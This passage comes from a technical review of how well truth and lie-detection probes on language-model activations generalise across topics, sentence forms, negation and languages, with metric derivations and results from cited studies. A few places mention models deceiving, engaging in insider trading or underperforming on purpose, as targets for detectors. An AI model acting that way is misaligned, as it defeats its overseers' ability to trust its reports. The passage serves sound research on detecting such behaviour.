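| Coin tossing on a hard target | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Floor and ceiling almost equal | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.642 | −14.5 | 0.90 | −0.09 |
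| Ceiling raised by a shortcut | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

PGR is easiest to interpret when the floor and ceiling are far apart. Differential elicitation is safer when they are close, because its denominator stays large. Recovered accuracy can give the same score, such as 0.83, to a probe that partly transfers and to one that guesses at random, so it means little without the raw accuracies.

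Any fault in the ceiling affects all three scores. A ceiling trained on the target is an in-distribution score, so it raises the worry behind selectivity, that the probe may have learned the task itself or found a shortcut. In GENIES, the correct answers in the datasets on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) matched particular prompts perfectly, so a model trained on them could score well by recognising the prompt. Clymer and colleagues therefore measured T on a copy of the data without those prompts. They also found signs that training on the target taught models new skills on some simple algorithmic tasks, and they limited that training to 650 examples. They accept that T remains imperfect. An inflated ceiling makes transfer look worse than it is, because the transferred probe gets no credit for ignoring a shortcut that exists only in the target.

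### When the threshold does not carry over

A probe can score every true statement in a target dataset above every false one and still misclassify half of the statements. Consider again the difference-in-means probe with w = (2, 0) and b = −4, built from true statements averaging (3, 1) and false ones averaging (1, 1). Suppose the first entry differs from its average by less than 1 in each group. True statements in the source dataset then score between 0 and 4 and false ones between −4 and 0, so the threshold at zero separates them.

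Now suppose that the target's sentences have a different form, and that this adds 3 to the first entry of every activation, true or false. In general, if every activation h moves by the same vector d, then

new score = w · (h + d) + b = old score + w · d

Here w · d is 6. True statements now score between 6 and 10, and false ones between 2 and 6. Every true statement still scores above every false one, so the AUROC is 1.0. But every score is positive, so the probe classifies every statement as true. If half the statements are true, its accuracy is 50%. Moving the threshold from 0 to 6 would restore its accuracy to 100%.

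Marks and Tegmark avoid this problem by subtracting the average activation from their data and training probes without a constant b. In the example, where half the target statements are true, this puts the threshold in the right place. It works less well if the share of true statements changes. With 10% true, the threshold moves to the average first entry, 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2, while the false statements run from 3 to 5. If the false statements are evenly spread, 40% of them are classified as true and accuracy is 64%, although the AUROC is still 1.0. Centring also needs a batch of target data, which Clymer and colleagues rule out by letting a model see only one target example at a time.

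The best threshold can differ greatly between datasets. For Llama 3 8B, Mishra and colleagues found that the best threshold on the probe's output probability was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patients' wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial questions. The AUROCs varied much less, from 0.68 to 0.80. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports best thresholds from 0.01 to 0.73 for classifiers of malicious prompts, depending on the dataset.

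A few labels from the target data can correct the threshold, but the probe may still be barely more accurate than a constant answer. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained probes on models that answer questions about videos, to predict whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer. In seven of its tests, the share of "ready" cases had shifted to between 13% and 29%, and the old threshold was 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. Using eight labelled videos to reset the threshold closed 93% of that gap. But even the best threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always answering "not ready". The probes were still useful for choosing between cases, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.76, but accuracy could not show this.

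*How well do truth probes generalise?* mostly avoids thresholds by checking whether the right answer to a question scores higher than the wrong answer to the same question. It is easier to do well on this test than on AUROC. If a probe scores one question's answers 9 (right) and 8 (wrong), and another's 2 (right) and 1 (wrong), it gets both questions right, but its AUROC is only 0.75 because the wrong answer with 8 outranks the right answer with 2. A lie detector given a single answer would have nothing to compare it with, so AUROC is a fairer measure for that use, and accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance is fairer still.

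### Choosing the sign and the layer without target labels

Truth probes are meant for problems where nobody can label the target, so there would be no target labels to tune the probe with. A transfer test that tunes the probe on target labels leaks information from the target into the probe.

The choice of a probe's sign is the clearest case of how target labels can inflate a transfer score. A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 on the target ranks a false statement above a true one about 80% of the time. An experimenter who flips the sign after looking at the target labels will report 0.8, but a user without labels would get 0.2. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some datasets where likely statements tend to be false. Choosing the sign separately for each dataset would have made these informative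 failures look like successes.

Mallen and colleagues choose each probe's sign on the source distribution. They do the same for randomly drawn directions, because an earlier experiment by Fabien Roger had found that some random probes reach a high AUROC just by having their sign chosen. Comparing a trained probe with these random ones shows how much the training added.

Choosing the layer by its target score leaks less information about the target labels per choice, but there are more choices. If a probe guesses at random on 200 target statements, its accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of 40 such probes, if independent, would be expected to reach nearly 58%. The real effect is smaller because layers of one model are not independent, but it appears in Mishra and colleagues' data. Their probes trained on shuffled labels averaged an AUROC of 0.488 over all layers.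 Picking the best layer for each model and style raised the average to between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on the style, and one probe reached 0.62.

The choice of layer also changes the measured drop in transfer. Mishra and colleagues' drop of 0.095, like the matrix above, uses the best layer for each target. When they chose the layer using only textbook questions, as someone without target labels would have to, the drop grew to 0.160. When they used the single layer with the best average over all four styles, the drop was 0.080, smaller than with the best layer for each target. This can only happen if the textbook score fell by more than the others, so a small drop may just reflect a lower textbook score.

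Choosing a probe with labels from the target datasets leaks information into the transfer test, even if the probe is then scored on fresh examples. *How well do truth probes generalise?* picks its best probe on validation data and reports results on test data, which guards against a probe that scored well by chance. But the validation data come from the target datasets, so the average recovered accuracy of 92.8% belongs to a probe chosen from 1,440 using target labels.

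Mallen and colleagues' earliest-informative-layer rule uses only source scores. It picks the first layer whose margin over chance reaches 95% of the best layer's margin, or the middle layer if every layer does worse than chance. Mallen and colleagues favored early layers because they saw that probes on late layers sometimes follow the model's output instead of the truth, even when they do equally well on the source. They learned this partly from transfer results on the same quirky models, so target labels influenced the design of the rule, though not the choice of layer for any particular probe. A test on new models and datasets would be cleaner.

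## Why a probe that fits its training data can fail elsewhere

Suppose every true statement in a training set is short and every false one is long. Labeling the examples by truth or by length then gives the same labels, so training the same kind of probe on the same activations gives the same w and b. As with ARC's direct translator and human simulator, researchers cannot use examples from the same source to tell whether the probe detects truth or length.

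Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and shows that if the labels are opposites throughout the target, a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. For example, if every true statement in the target is long and every false one is short, an AUROC of 0.1 for truth is the same result as 0.9 for shortness.

In a test dataset, as in a training dataset, something other than truth can predict the labels. In one dataset from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, all the truthful answers followed the default system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation), and all the false ones followed a prompt for a persona that denies facts, so the prompt alone predicted every label. When the experimenters put both kinds of answer after the persona prompt, some probes that had scored well before scored below chance.

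### How the training method breaks the tie

If the activations contain information about truth but not about length, the probe can only learn truth. If they contain both, what the probe learns depends on the training method. For example, logistic regression can use an entry of the activation vector whose average is the same for true and false statements, but difference in means cannot.

Suppose two true statements have activations (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so difference in means gives w = (2, 0) and, with the threshold at zero, classifies only half of the statements correctly. The widest-margin boundary, which logistic regression approaches if nothing penalises large weights, has w proportional to (1, −1) and classifies all four correctly, because subtracting the second entry cancels noise in the first. Now suppose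 that in the target data the first entry is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while the second is 2 or −2 at random. The first entry no longer contains noise, so subtracting the second adds noise instead of cancelling it. Difference in means now classifies every statement correctly, and logistic regression only half.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means and logistic regression also choose different directions in practice. They trained both probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements about cities, and the probes had very similar accuracies on statements about Spanish words. They then added each probe's direction to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words. The difference-in-means direction moved the model's true-or-false output 77% of the way to its usual output for true statements, while the logistic regression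 direction moved it only 13%.

When a probe transfers poorly, the same training data may still yield a direction that transfers better. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on reports by a model that had engaged in insider trading, where its AUROC was 0.706. They then restricted the probe to about 15 principal components, which are directions of large variation in the source activations, and retrained it on the same source labels. The AUROC rose to 0.929. They chose the components using target labels, so this is an upper bound on what source training could achieve. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of source examples alone, the AUROC was 0.881. On a second target, deliberate underperformance, having the language model choose the components raised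 the AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662, against an upper bound of 0.832.

### The XOR argument

In 2024 Samuel Marks described a way for transfer to fail even if no ordinary feature of the text tracks truth in the training data. The XOR ("exclusive or") of two features is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Let a be 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and let b be a context feature, such as whether the statement follows the name "Alice". If b is always 0 in the training data and always 1 in the target data, a XOR b equals a on every training example and is the opposite of a on every target example, so a probe that learned a XOR b instead of a would fit the training data and fail on the target.

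Suppose the model represents a, b and a XOR b along three orthogonal directions. Let s_a be the distance between the averages for a = 1 and a = 0 along the first direction, and s_x the corresponding distance for a XOR b along the third. In the source, the average true activation minus the average false one is

w = (s_a, 0, s_x)

This is the difference-in-means probe. In the target, the XOR part changes sign, so the same subtraction gives (s_a, 0, −s_x). The probe's signal, meaning the gap between its average scores for true and false statements, is w multiplied by these differences:

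source signal = s_a² + s_x²

target signal = s_a² − s_x²

The AUROCs below also assume independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| s_a | s_x | Source signal | Target signal | Source AUROC | Target AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

When truth has a larger separation than XOR, the probe performs worse in the target but still above chance. When the separations are equal, it performs at chance, and when XOR has the larger separation, its predictions are reversed. The probes in the first and last cases have the same source AUROC, so no in-distribution test could distinguish them.

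With several context features, the losses add up. If s_a is 2 and five context features each have an XOR with truth of strength 1, the source signal is 4 + 5 = 9. Each context feature that changes in the target subtracts 2, so the signal falls to −1 when all five change. This fits Marks's observation that probes usually get worse gradually as the target becomes less like the source.

### Do models represent XORs?

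Marks set out to disprove a claim by Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that models represent XORs of features even when they have no obvious use for them. Marks thought this implausible, partly because N features have about 2^N possible XOR combinations. To test the claim, he put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, some of which contained "not", and trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop.

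Linear probes could read the XOR of "has Alice" and "has not" almost perfectly, although the model has no apparent reason to compute it. A probe that can read only the two separate features could reach 75% accuracy, because "at least one is present" matches the XOR in three of the four combinations. When Marks scrambled the model's weights, probes could still read the two features but no longer beat 75% on their XOR. This is evidence against the idea that any large network would represent XORs by chance.

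The claim may not hold for every model. One commenter probed a different model for the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of a product review and got no more than 75% accuracy. Another reported that the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only in its last layer, at one stage of training.

Marks also found that a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked on "Bob" statements. In terms of the derivation, s_x must have been small compared with s_a. Similarly, in a picture of the activations, the name and "not" were visible among the first three principal components, but their XOR was visible only from about the sixth.

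Shah replied that this is expected, because representing basic features helps a model more, so those features should have larger separations. A truth feature twice as strong as its XOR could still outweigh it after the sign change. Another commenter suggested that XORs arise as a side effect, because a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. Under both explanations, s_x should be small. Shah also regarded the XOR problem as an ordinary spurious correlation, since a and a XOR b agree in the training data. Marks agreed but thought the problem was harder to fix, because nobody can vary every logical combination of features in a dataset.

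A small network in *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) supports the side-effect explanation. Newgas trained it to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, but its neurons also allowed a linear readout of any other logical function of a pair, including XOR. Newgas's simplified table of neuron outputs implies that reading the XOR takes weights about twice as large as reading a single input. A probe with a penalty on large weights would therefore favour the single input.

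For some context features the XOR is strong. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled activations as

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The product τp changes sign exactly as the XOR does, which would explain why probes trained only on affirmative sentences often fail on negated ones. The vectors t_G and t_P don't even have to be orthogonal. Training on affirmative statements gives a direction proportional to t_G + t_P, the difference between true and false negated statements is proportional to t_G − t_P, and their product is |t_G|² − |t_P|².

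### Superposition and new combinations

The derivation gave every feature its own orthogonal direction, but a model may have more features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can store the extra features if few features are active at once, which the paper calls superposition. The networks had two dimensions for five features. When features were often active, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, they stored all five, with directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

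The cost is interference. If feature j has strength z_j and direction v_j, a linear probe's score is

w · h = z₁(w · v₁) + z₂(w · v₂) + …

so every active feature whose direction is not orthogonal to w changes the score. In the pentagon, let each feature be on or off and each direction have length 1. A probe for feature 1 with w = v₁ scores 1 when only feature 1 is on, 0.31 for either neighbour alone, and −0.81 for either of the others. If the training data never have two features on together, a threshold of 0.5 is perfect. But when both neighbours are on without feature 1, the score is 0.62 and the probe wrongly reports feature 1. When features 1 and 3 are on, the score is 0.19 and the probe misses it.

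No linear probe for feature 1 can get all the pairs right. The activation is zero when no features are on and 0.62v₁ when only feature 1's two neighbours are on. Feature 1 is off in both cases, so the probe would have to classify both points, and every point between them, as "off". One of the points between them is 0.19v₁, which is also the midpoint between the activation for features 1 and 3 and the activation for features 1 and 4. Feature 1 is on in both of those pairs, so the probe would also have to classify 0.19v₁ as "on", which is a contradiction. A nonlinear method can still work, because all 16 states with at most two features on produce different activations.

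Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, in which activations are sums of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can read each feature. With m features and at most k active at once, nonlinear methods need on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, while linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). For a million features with 100 active, setting the unknown constants to 1 gives about 920 dimensions for nonlinear methods and 20,000 for linear probes, so activations with 4,096 entries would be enough only for the nonlinear methods. The linear bound assumes that probes must be able to read every feature, so a model could still give truth a direction with unusually little interference from other features.

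Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, show how a probe can fit its training data but fail on new combinations of concepts. In their simplest simulation, three concepts share two dimensions. Concepts 1 and 2 appear together in the training data, as do concepts 2 and 3, but concepts 1 and 3 appear together only in the test data. A probe for concept 1 can fit the training data by treating signs of concept 3 as evidence against concept 1, and it then fails when the two appear together. In larger simulations with up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached 83% accuracy on new combinations. A nonlinear method that learned the concepts' directions from data reached 92%, and one given the true directions reached about 97%.

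All of this evidence of failure comes from synthetic data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared methods on text classification with the language model Gemma-2-2B, where the nonlinear method averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%, but those tests did not withhold any combinations. They know of no public natural-text benchmark that withholds them. Superposition is a plausible cause of poor transfer in truth probes, but nobody has shown that it is the actual cause.

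### Varied training data and scores below chance

If these arguments are right, more varied training contexts should improve transfer. Suppose a share q of the training statements have b = 0, the rest have b = 1, and half of each group are true. The XOR part of w shrinks to (2q − 1)s_x, so the signal where b = 1 becomes

s_a² − (2q − 1)s_x²

For the reversed probe in the table, with s_a = 1 and s_x = 2, drawing 10% of the training data from the new context changes the signal there only from −3 to −2.2. An even split between the two contexts removes the XOR part and gives a signal of 1. The AUROC is then 0.76 in both contexts, whereas training only on the original context gave 0.94 in that context and 0.17 in the new one. A researcher who tested only in the original context would therefore prefer the narrower training set.

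Marks and Tegmark found some support for this prediction. Adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y" improved average accuracy on their other datasets, most of which have nothing to do with comparing numbers. This also doubled the number of training examples, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Variety also helps only with contexts that researchers think to include and can label. In a discussion of Bürger and colleagues' results, a reader asked whether t_G might combine features that would reverse in, say, French text. The person who replied conceded that nobody can test every possible shift to rule this out.

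By the same arguments, scores far below chance are also informative. An AUROC of 0.1 means that the probe ranks statements by something closely tied to truth, but in reverse. Jayabahu stresses that such a score is not evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth. The score also doesn't identify the feature responsible, which could be an XOR or something simpler, such as how likely the text is. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about Spanish words correlated with their truth at 0.95, but at −0.89 when the statements contained "not".

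Scores slightly below chance may only reflect how the researcher split the data. Marks's scrambled network produced some accuracies below 50%, and he and his commenters traced these to the random split of a small, balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true, and the training set happens to include all five true ones and three of the false ones. The two remaining statements are false, so a probe that learns to associate India with truth will get both wrong.

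## Transfer across topics and sentence forms

Burns and colleagues ran one of the first transfer tests of a truth probe. They trained CCS on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. The datasets involve different judgements, such as whether a product review is positive, what a news story is about, whether one sentence follows from another and how a short story should end. The labels also changed, from "Yes" and "No" in one dataset to "Positive" and "Negative" in another, so a probe that had only learned that "Yes" is usually right would have failed.

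On most datasets, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the dataset itself. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, 0.6 percentage points above the average without transfer. Burns and colleagues guess that right and wrong answers differ more clearly in a model's activations when the task is easy.

This test was lenient. They chose each probe's sign using the test labels, so a probe that ranked a new dataset backwards would still have counted as a success. They also centred the activations separately for each prompt, which removes many of the shifts that would make a threshold inaccurate. CCS was also much weaker on GPT-J, where it reached 61.7% accuracy without transfer. GPT-J is the only one of their six models that, like most current language models, predicts each word from the words before it.

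In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) changed only the topic between training and testing. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Their probe was a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell used five layers from each of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b.

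Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this experiment on the larger LLaMA-30b and added a dataset about capitals. At the last layer, accuracy on the held-out topic ranged from 72% for animals and companies to 87% for cities and 97% for capitals. The capitals result is weak evidence of transfer to new topics, because that dataset overlaps heavily with the one about cities. They also kept the best of ten probes for each result, so all the figures are slightly too high. Still, a probe that had learned only facts about particular topics could not have done this well on animals or inventions.

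### Statements that contain "not"

Nearly all of these statements were affirmative, so Levinstein and Herrmann made new test sets by negating statements about scientific facts and companies. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and the label changed from true to false. About half of the negated statements were true. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after wider training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, after wider training |
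|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

Without wider training, five of the six scores on negated statements are below 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and contains no negation" as one property a probe might detect instead of truth. A probe for that property would classify every negated statement as false and be right about half the time. A score of 37% is worse than that, so these probes must have learned something that partly reverses when "not" appears.

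For the wider training, Levinstein and Herrmann used all seven affirmative datasets, plus the negated statements from whichever topic they were not testing. Accuracy rose above chance but stayed low, and they concluded that the probes were probably not finding a representation of truth. However, this was a weak test of whether varied training data can fix the problem. When they tested on negated facts, only 550 of the roughly 16,600 training statements (3%) were negated. In the earlier difference-in-means derivation, a share that small removes only about 7% of the XOR part of w, though this is a rough guide because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were neural networks. The training data also included the affirmative version of each test statement, so a probe that had memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to get its negation wrong.

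CCS did no better in their tests. They trained it on pairs made of a statement and its negation, and it reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had learned to detect "not". Centring the two groups is meant to prevent this, and for a linear probe it mostly does, because both groups then have the same average score. But these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, which can use other differences between the groups, such as their spread. The failure is not general, since a linear CCS probe that Bürger and colleagues later trained on the same kind of pairs averaged 82.3% on topics held out of training.

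Levinstein and Herrmann compare the negation failure to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and therefore calls a cow on sand a camel. More pictures of cows on sand would fix that classifier, and more negated statements may fix a truth probe. But this would not answer their conceptual objection that a better dataset can't rule out every alternative to truth. People who believe that the earth orbits the sun also reject the claim that it doesn't, so adding negated statements doesn't separate truth from common belief. Labelling mistakes can also favour the wrong property. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset of scientific facts includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If such a claim is labelled "true", a probe for common belief fits the data better than a probe for truth.

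### Truth and likelihood

Language models learn to predict text, so a probe might be detecting how likely a statement's text is instead of whether the statement is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark built datasets that can distinguish the two. Each basic dataset contains only simple, undisputed statements about one topic, written from one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Other datasets negate these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or".

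They also tried to keep other shortcuts out. Many of the world's large cities are in China, so many true statements end in "China". They drew the countries for the false statements at the same frequencies so that the last word alone wouldn't predict the label. For the statements joined by "and", they made each half independently true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so the whole statement is true half the time. They read the activation at the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, whether or not the statements were true.

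Negation is useful here because it separates truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation r between the truth of each statement and the log probability that the model assigns to it. From r one can estimate how a probe would score if it read only likelihood. If half the statements are true, and the log probabilities of the true and false ones are normally distributed with equal spread, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations is

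d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Dataset | Correlation of truth with likelihood | Estimated AUROC of a probe that reads only likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish words, negated | −0.89 | below 0.01 |

Such a probe would classify the affirmative datasets almost perfectly and get nearly all the negated Spanish statements wrong. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites classified more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish statements correctly, on both LLaMA-2-13B and 70B and with every training method. Likelihood alone would also do very well on these statements, which affects how to interpret this striking transfer from numbers to vocabulary.

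The negated datasets provide better evidence. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the affirmative ones in training, average transfer improved, mainly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words. A probe that tracks likelihood could not fit both halves of that training set, let alone transfer to the negated Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes for likely text on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes scored below chance on some datasets but, as one would expect, did well on the affirmative Spanish statements.

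These results are good evidence that the models represent something about truth beyond likelihood. Common belief could also explain them, as Marks and Tegmark accept, because the statements they used are all uncontroversial.

Transfer also improved with model size. In plots of LLaMA-2-7B's activations for number comparisons, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" was the opposite of the direction for "smaller than". In LLaMA-2-70B, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models mostly represent surface features and that larger ones also represent more abstract properties that many kinds of statement share.

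### A direction that flips with negation

The same change can happen between the layers of one model. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in somewhat later layers and lined up in still later ones. Marks and Tegmark think the early layers may represent something like "close association", such as that between Beijing and China, which matches truth only in statements without "not". Poulis and colleagues later found that the negation failure occurs only in early layers.

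Bürger and colleagues turned this picture into the formula introduced earlier, h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P. They call t_G the general truth direction and t_P, which flips with negation, the polarity-sensitive one. The table compares τp with the XOR of a (1 for true statements) and b (1 for negated ones):

| Statement | a (true) | b (negated) | a XOR b | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
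| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In every row, τp = 2(a XOR b) − 1, so the two columns carry the same information. But τp is also 1 exactly when the statement mentions France, the country Paris is in, so it gives the truth of the claim without its "not". This would be useful to a model, which can first recall where Paris is and then apply the negation. These four kinds of statement cannot distinguish this simpler feature from an XOR of truth and negation, because the two always agree. The simpler reading seems more plausible, since it also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in the early layers.

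Bürger and colleagues found the two directions using activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B for statements on six topics, half of them negated. They subtracted each dataset's average activation, then chose the t_G and t_P that minimized the squared error between the formula and the activations. They tested both directions on a topic left out of training. The general direction was highly accurate for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate for affirmative statements, but its accuracy was near zero for negated ones, as the formula predicts.

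"Truth is Universal: Robust Detection of Lies in LLMs" also tested whether two directions are enough to capture how activations vary with truth. It averaged the centred activations of true and false statements separately in each dataset, which left mostly variation related to truth, then found the principal components of these averages. For affirmative statements, one component accounted for about 60% of this variation. With negated statements included, the first two accounted for more than 60% and lay close to the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93 (1 would mean the same direction). Including statements with "and" or "or" did not add a third large component.

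Two directions only approximate how the model represents truth, because some smaller structure remains outside them. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. This suggests that the model has features that track truth within one topic only, so they balanced the topics in their training data. With both directions removed, a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements no longer transferred to statements with "and" or "or", but adding "and" statements to its training data restored transfer to both.

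Their own probe, called TTPD, scores each statement along t_G and along a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It adjusts the first score for the statement's length and feeds both into a logistic regression. They trained this probe and two others on both affirmative and negated statements:

| Method | Accuracy on a new topic (%) | Accuracy on "and" and "or" statements (%) |
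|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 | 75.1 |
| Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.2 |
| CCS | 82.3 | 69.7 |

The two-direction account does no better than ordinary logistic regression on new topics, as long as the training data include negated statements. It does somewhat better on new sentence forms, but all three probes lose accuracy on them. Without knowing the highest accuracy a probe could reach on the "and" and "or" statements, one can't tell how much of this loss comes from poor transfer. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate in later layers when their logical structure is more complex, so a layer chosen for simple statements may be too early for "and" and "or" statements.

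### Negation in larger models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, questioned whether the probe causes the negation failure. For each of the same six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. They used eight Llama models and four training methods, including difference in means and a small neural network, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

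| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct version | 6 |

The four methods gave almost the same results on all but the weakest models. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are good enough, and that the inconsistency lies in the less capable language models. The trend with capability agrees with Marks and Tegmark's results. Using the same facts in the training and test statements made the test harder in one respect, because a probe that had memorised which names belong together would have scored below 0.5.

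But an AUROC just above 0.5 is easy to reach. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, if the noise is alike in both groups, a difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements scores above 0.5 whenever t_G is even slightly longer than t_P. A success therefore shows only that the general direction is stronger than the polarity-sensitive one, which may still be present.

Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their main comparison, partly because they expect the affirmative and general truth directions to align as models improve. In one test on reading-comprehension questions, TTPD's outputs also closely resembled those of difference in means. Their argument would be more convincing if they had shown AUROCs near 1 on negated statements in the large models, since most AUROCs could exceed 0.5 even with a substantial t_P.

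Bao and colleagues also trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on statements with "and" and "or". For Llama-3.1-8B, every probe beat chance on every topic, with lower scores for "or" on three of the six topics. Bao and colleagues then checked that the probes had not constructed the truth direction themselves by replacing the model's weights with random ones and repeating an in-distribution test on statements about animals. The AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, and with only about 50 test statements, even 0.58 could easily be due to chance. The model's training must therefore have supplied most of what the probes used.

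They then changed the form of the text further, from statements to questions with answers. The same probes, still trained only on simple statements, did better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself. The score from training on the target dataset is therefore not always an upper limit for probes trained on other data.

On trivia questions, Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter 20 sampled answers per question. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers. Of the accepted answers, 64.1% were correct, compared with 55.3% of all the answers. These figures imply that the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones, which makes it somewhat useful as a filter.

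### Typos, word order and translation

A poor transfer score can also mean that the model no longer represents whether the target text is true, so no probe could detect it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied this possibility by training a new probe for each altered version of their data. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering the words to sound like Yoda from Star Wars ("Much to learn, you still have"). They used ten models and four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's.

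They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity. For a text of N tokens, this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token given the tokens before it))

A model's perplexity on a text is 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1, and 50 if it gives every token a probability of 0.02. Haller and colleagues found, for one family of models with public training data, that texts with higher perplexity contain rarer word sequences.

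Linear and nonlinear probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. Typos, stray punctuation and Yoda's word order lowered the AUROC roughly in line with how much they raised perplexity. The decline was about as steep for exam questions that the model had answered correctly as for the full set. But translation lowered the AUROC without noticeably raising perplexity.

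Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on how closely a statement resembles their training text. The evidence is strongest where the meaning clearly survives, as with Yoda's word order. Heavy typos may make a name unreadable, and machine translation may introduce errors, so some altered statements may no longer match their truth labels. Because the researchers trained a new probe on each version, the results also don't show whether a probe trained on ordinary English would work in French. They do show that a transfer test on damaged text needs its own estimate of the best achievable accuracy. Without one, researchers may attribute a failure in the model to the probe.

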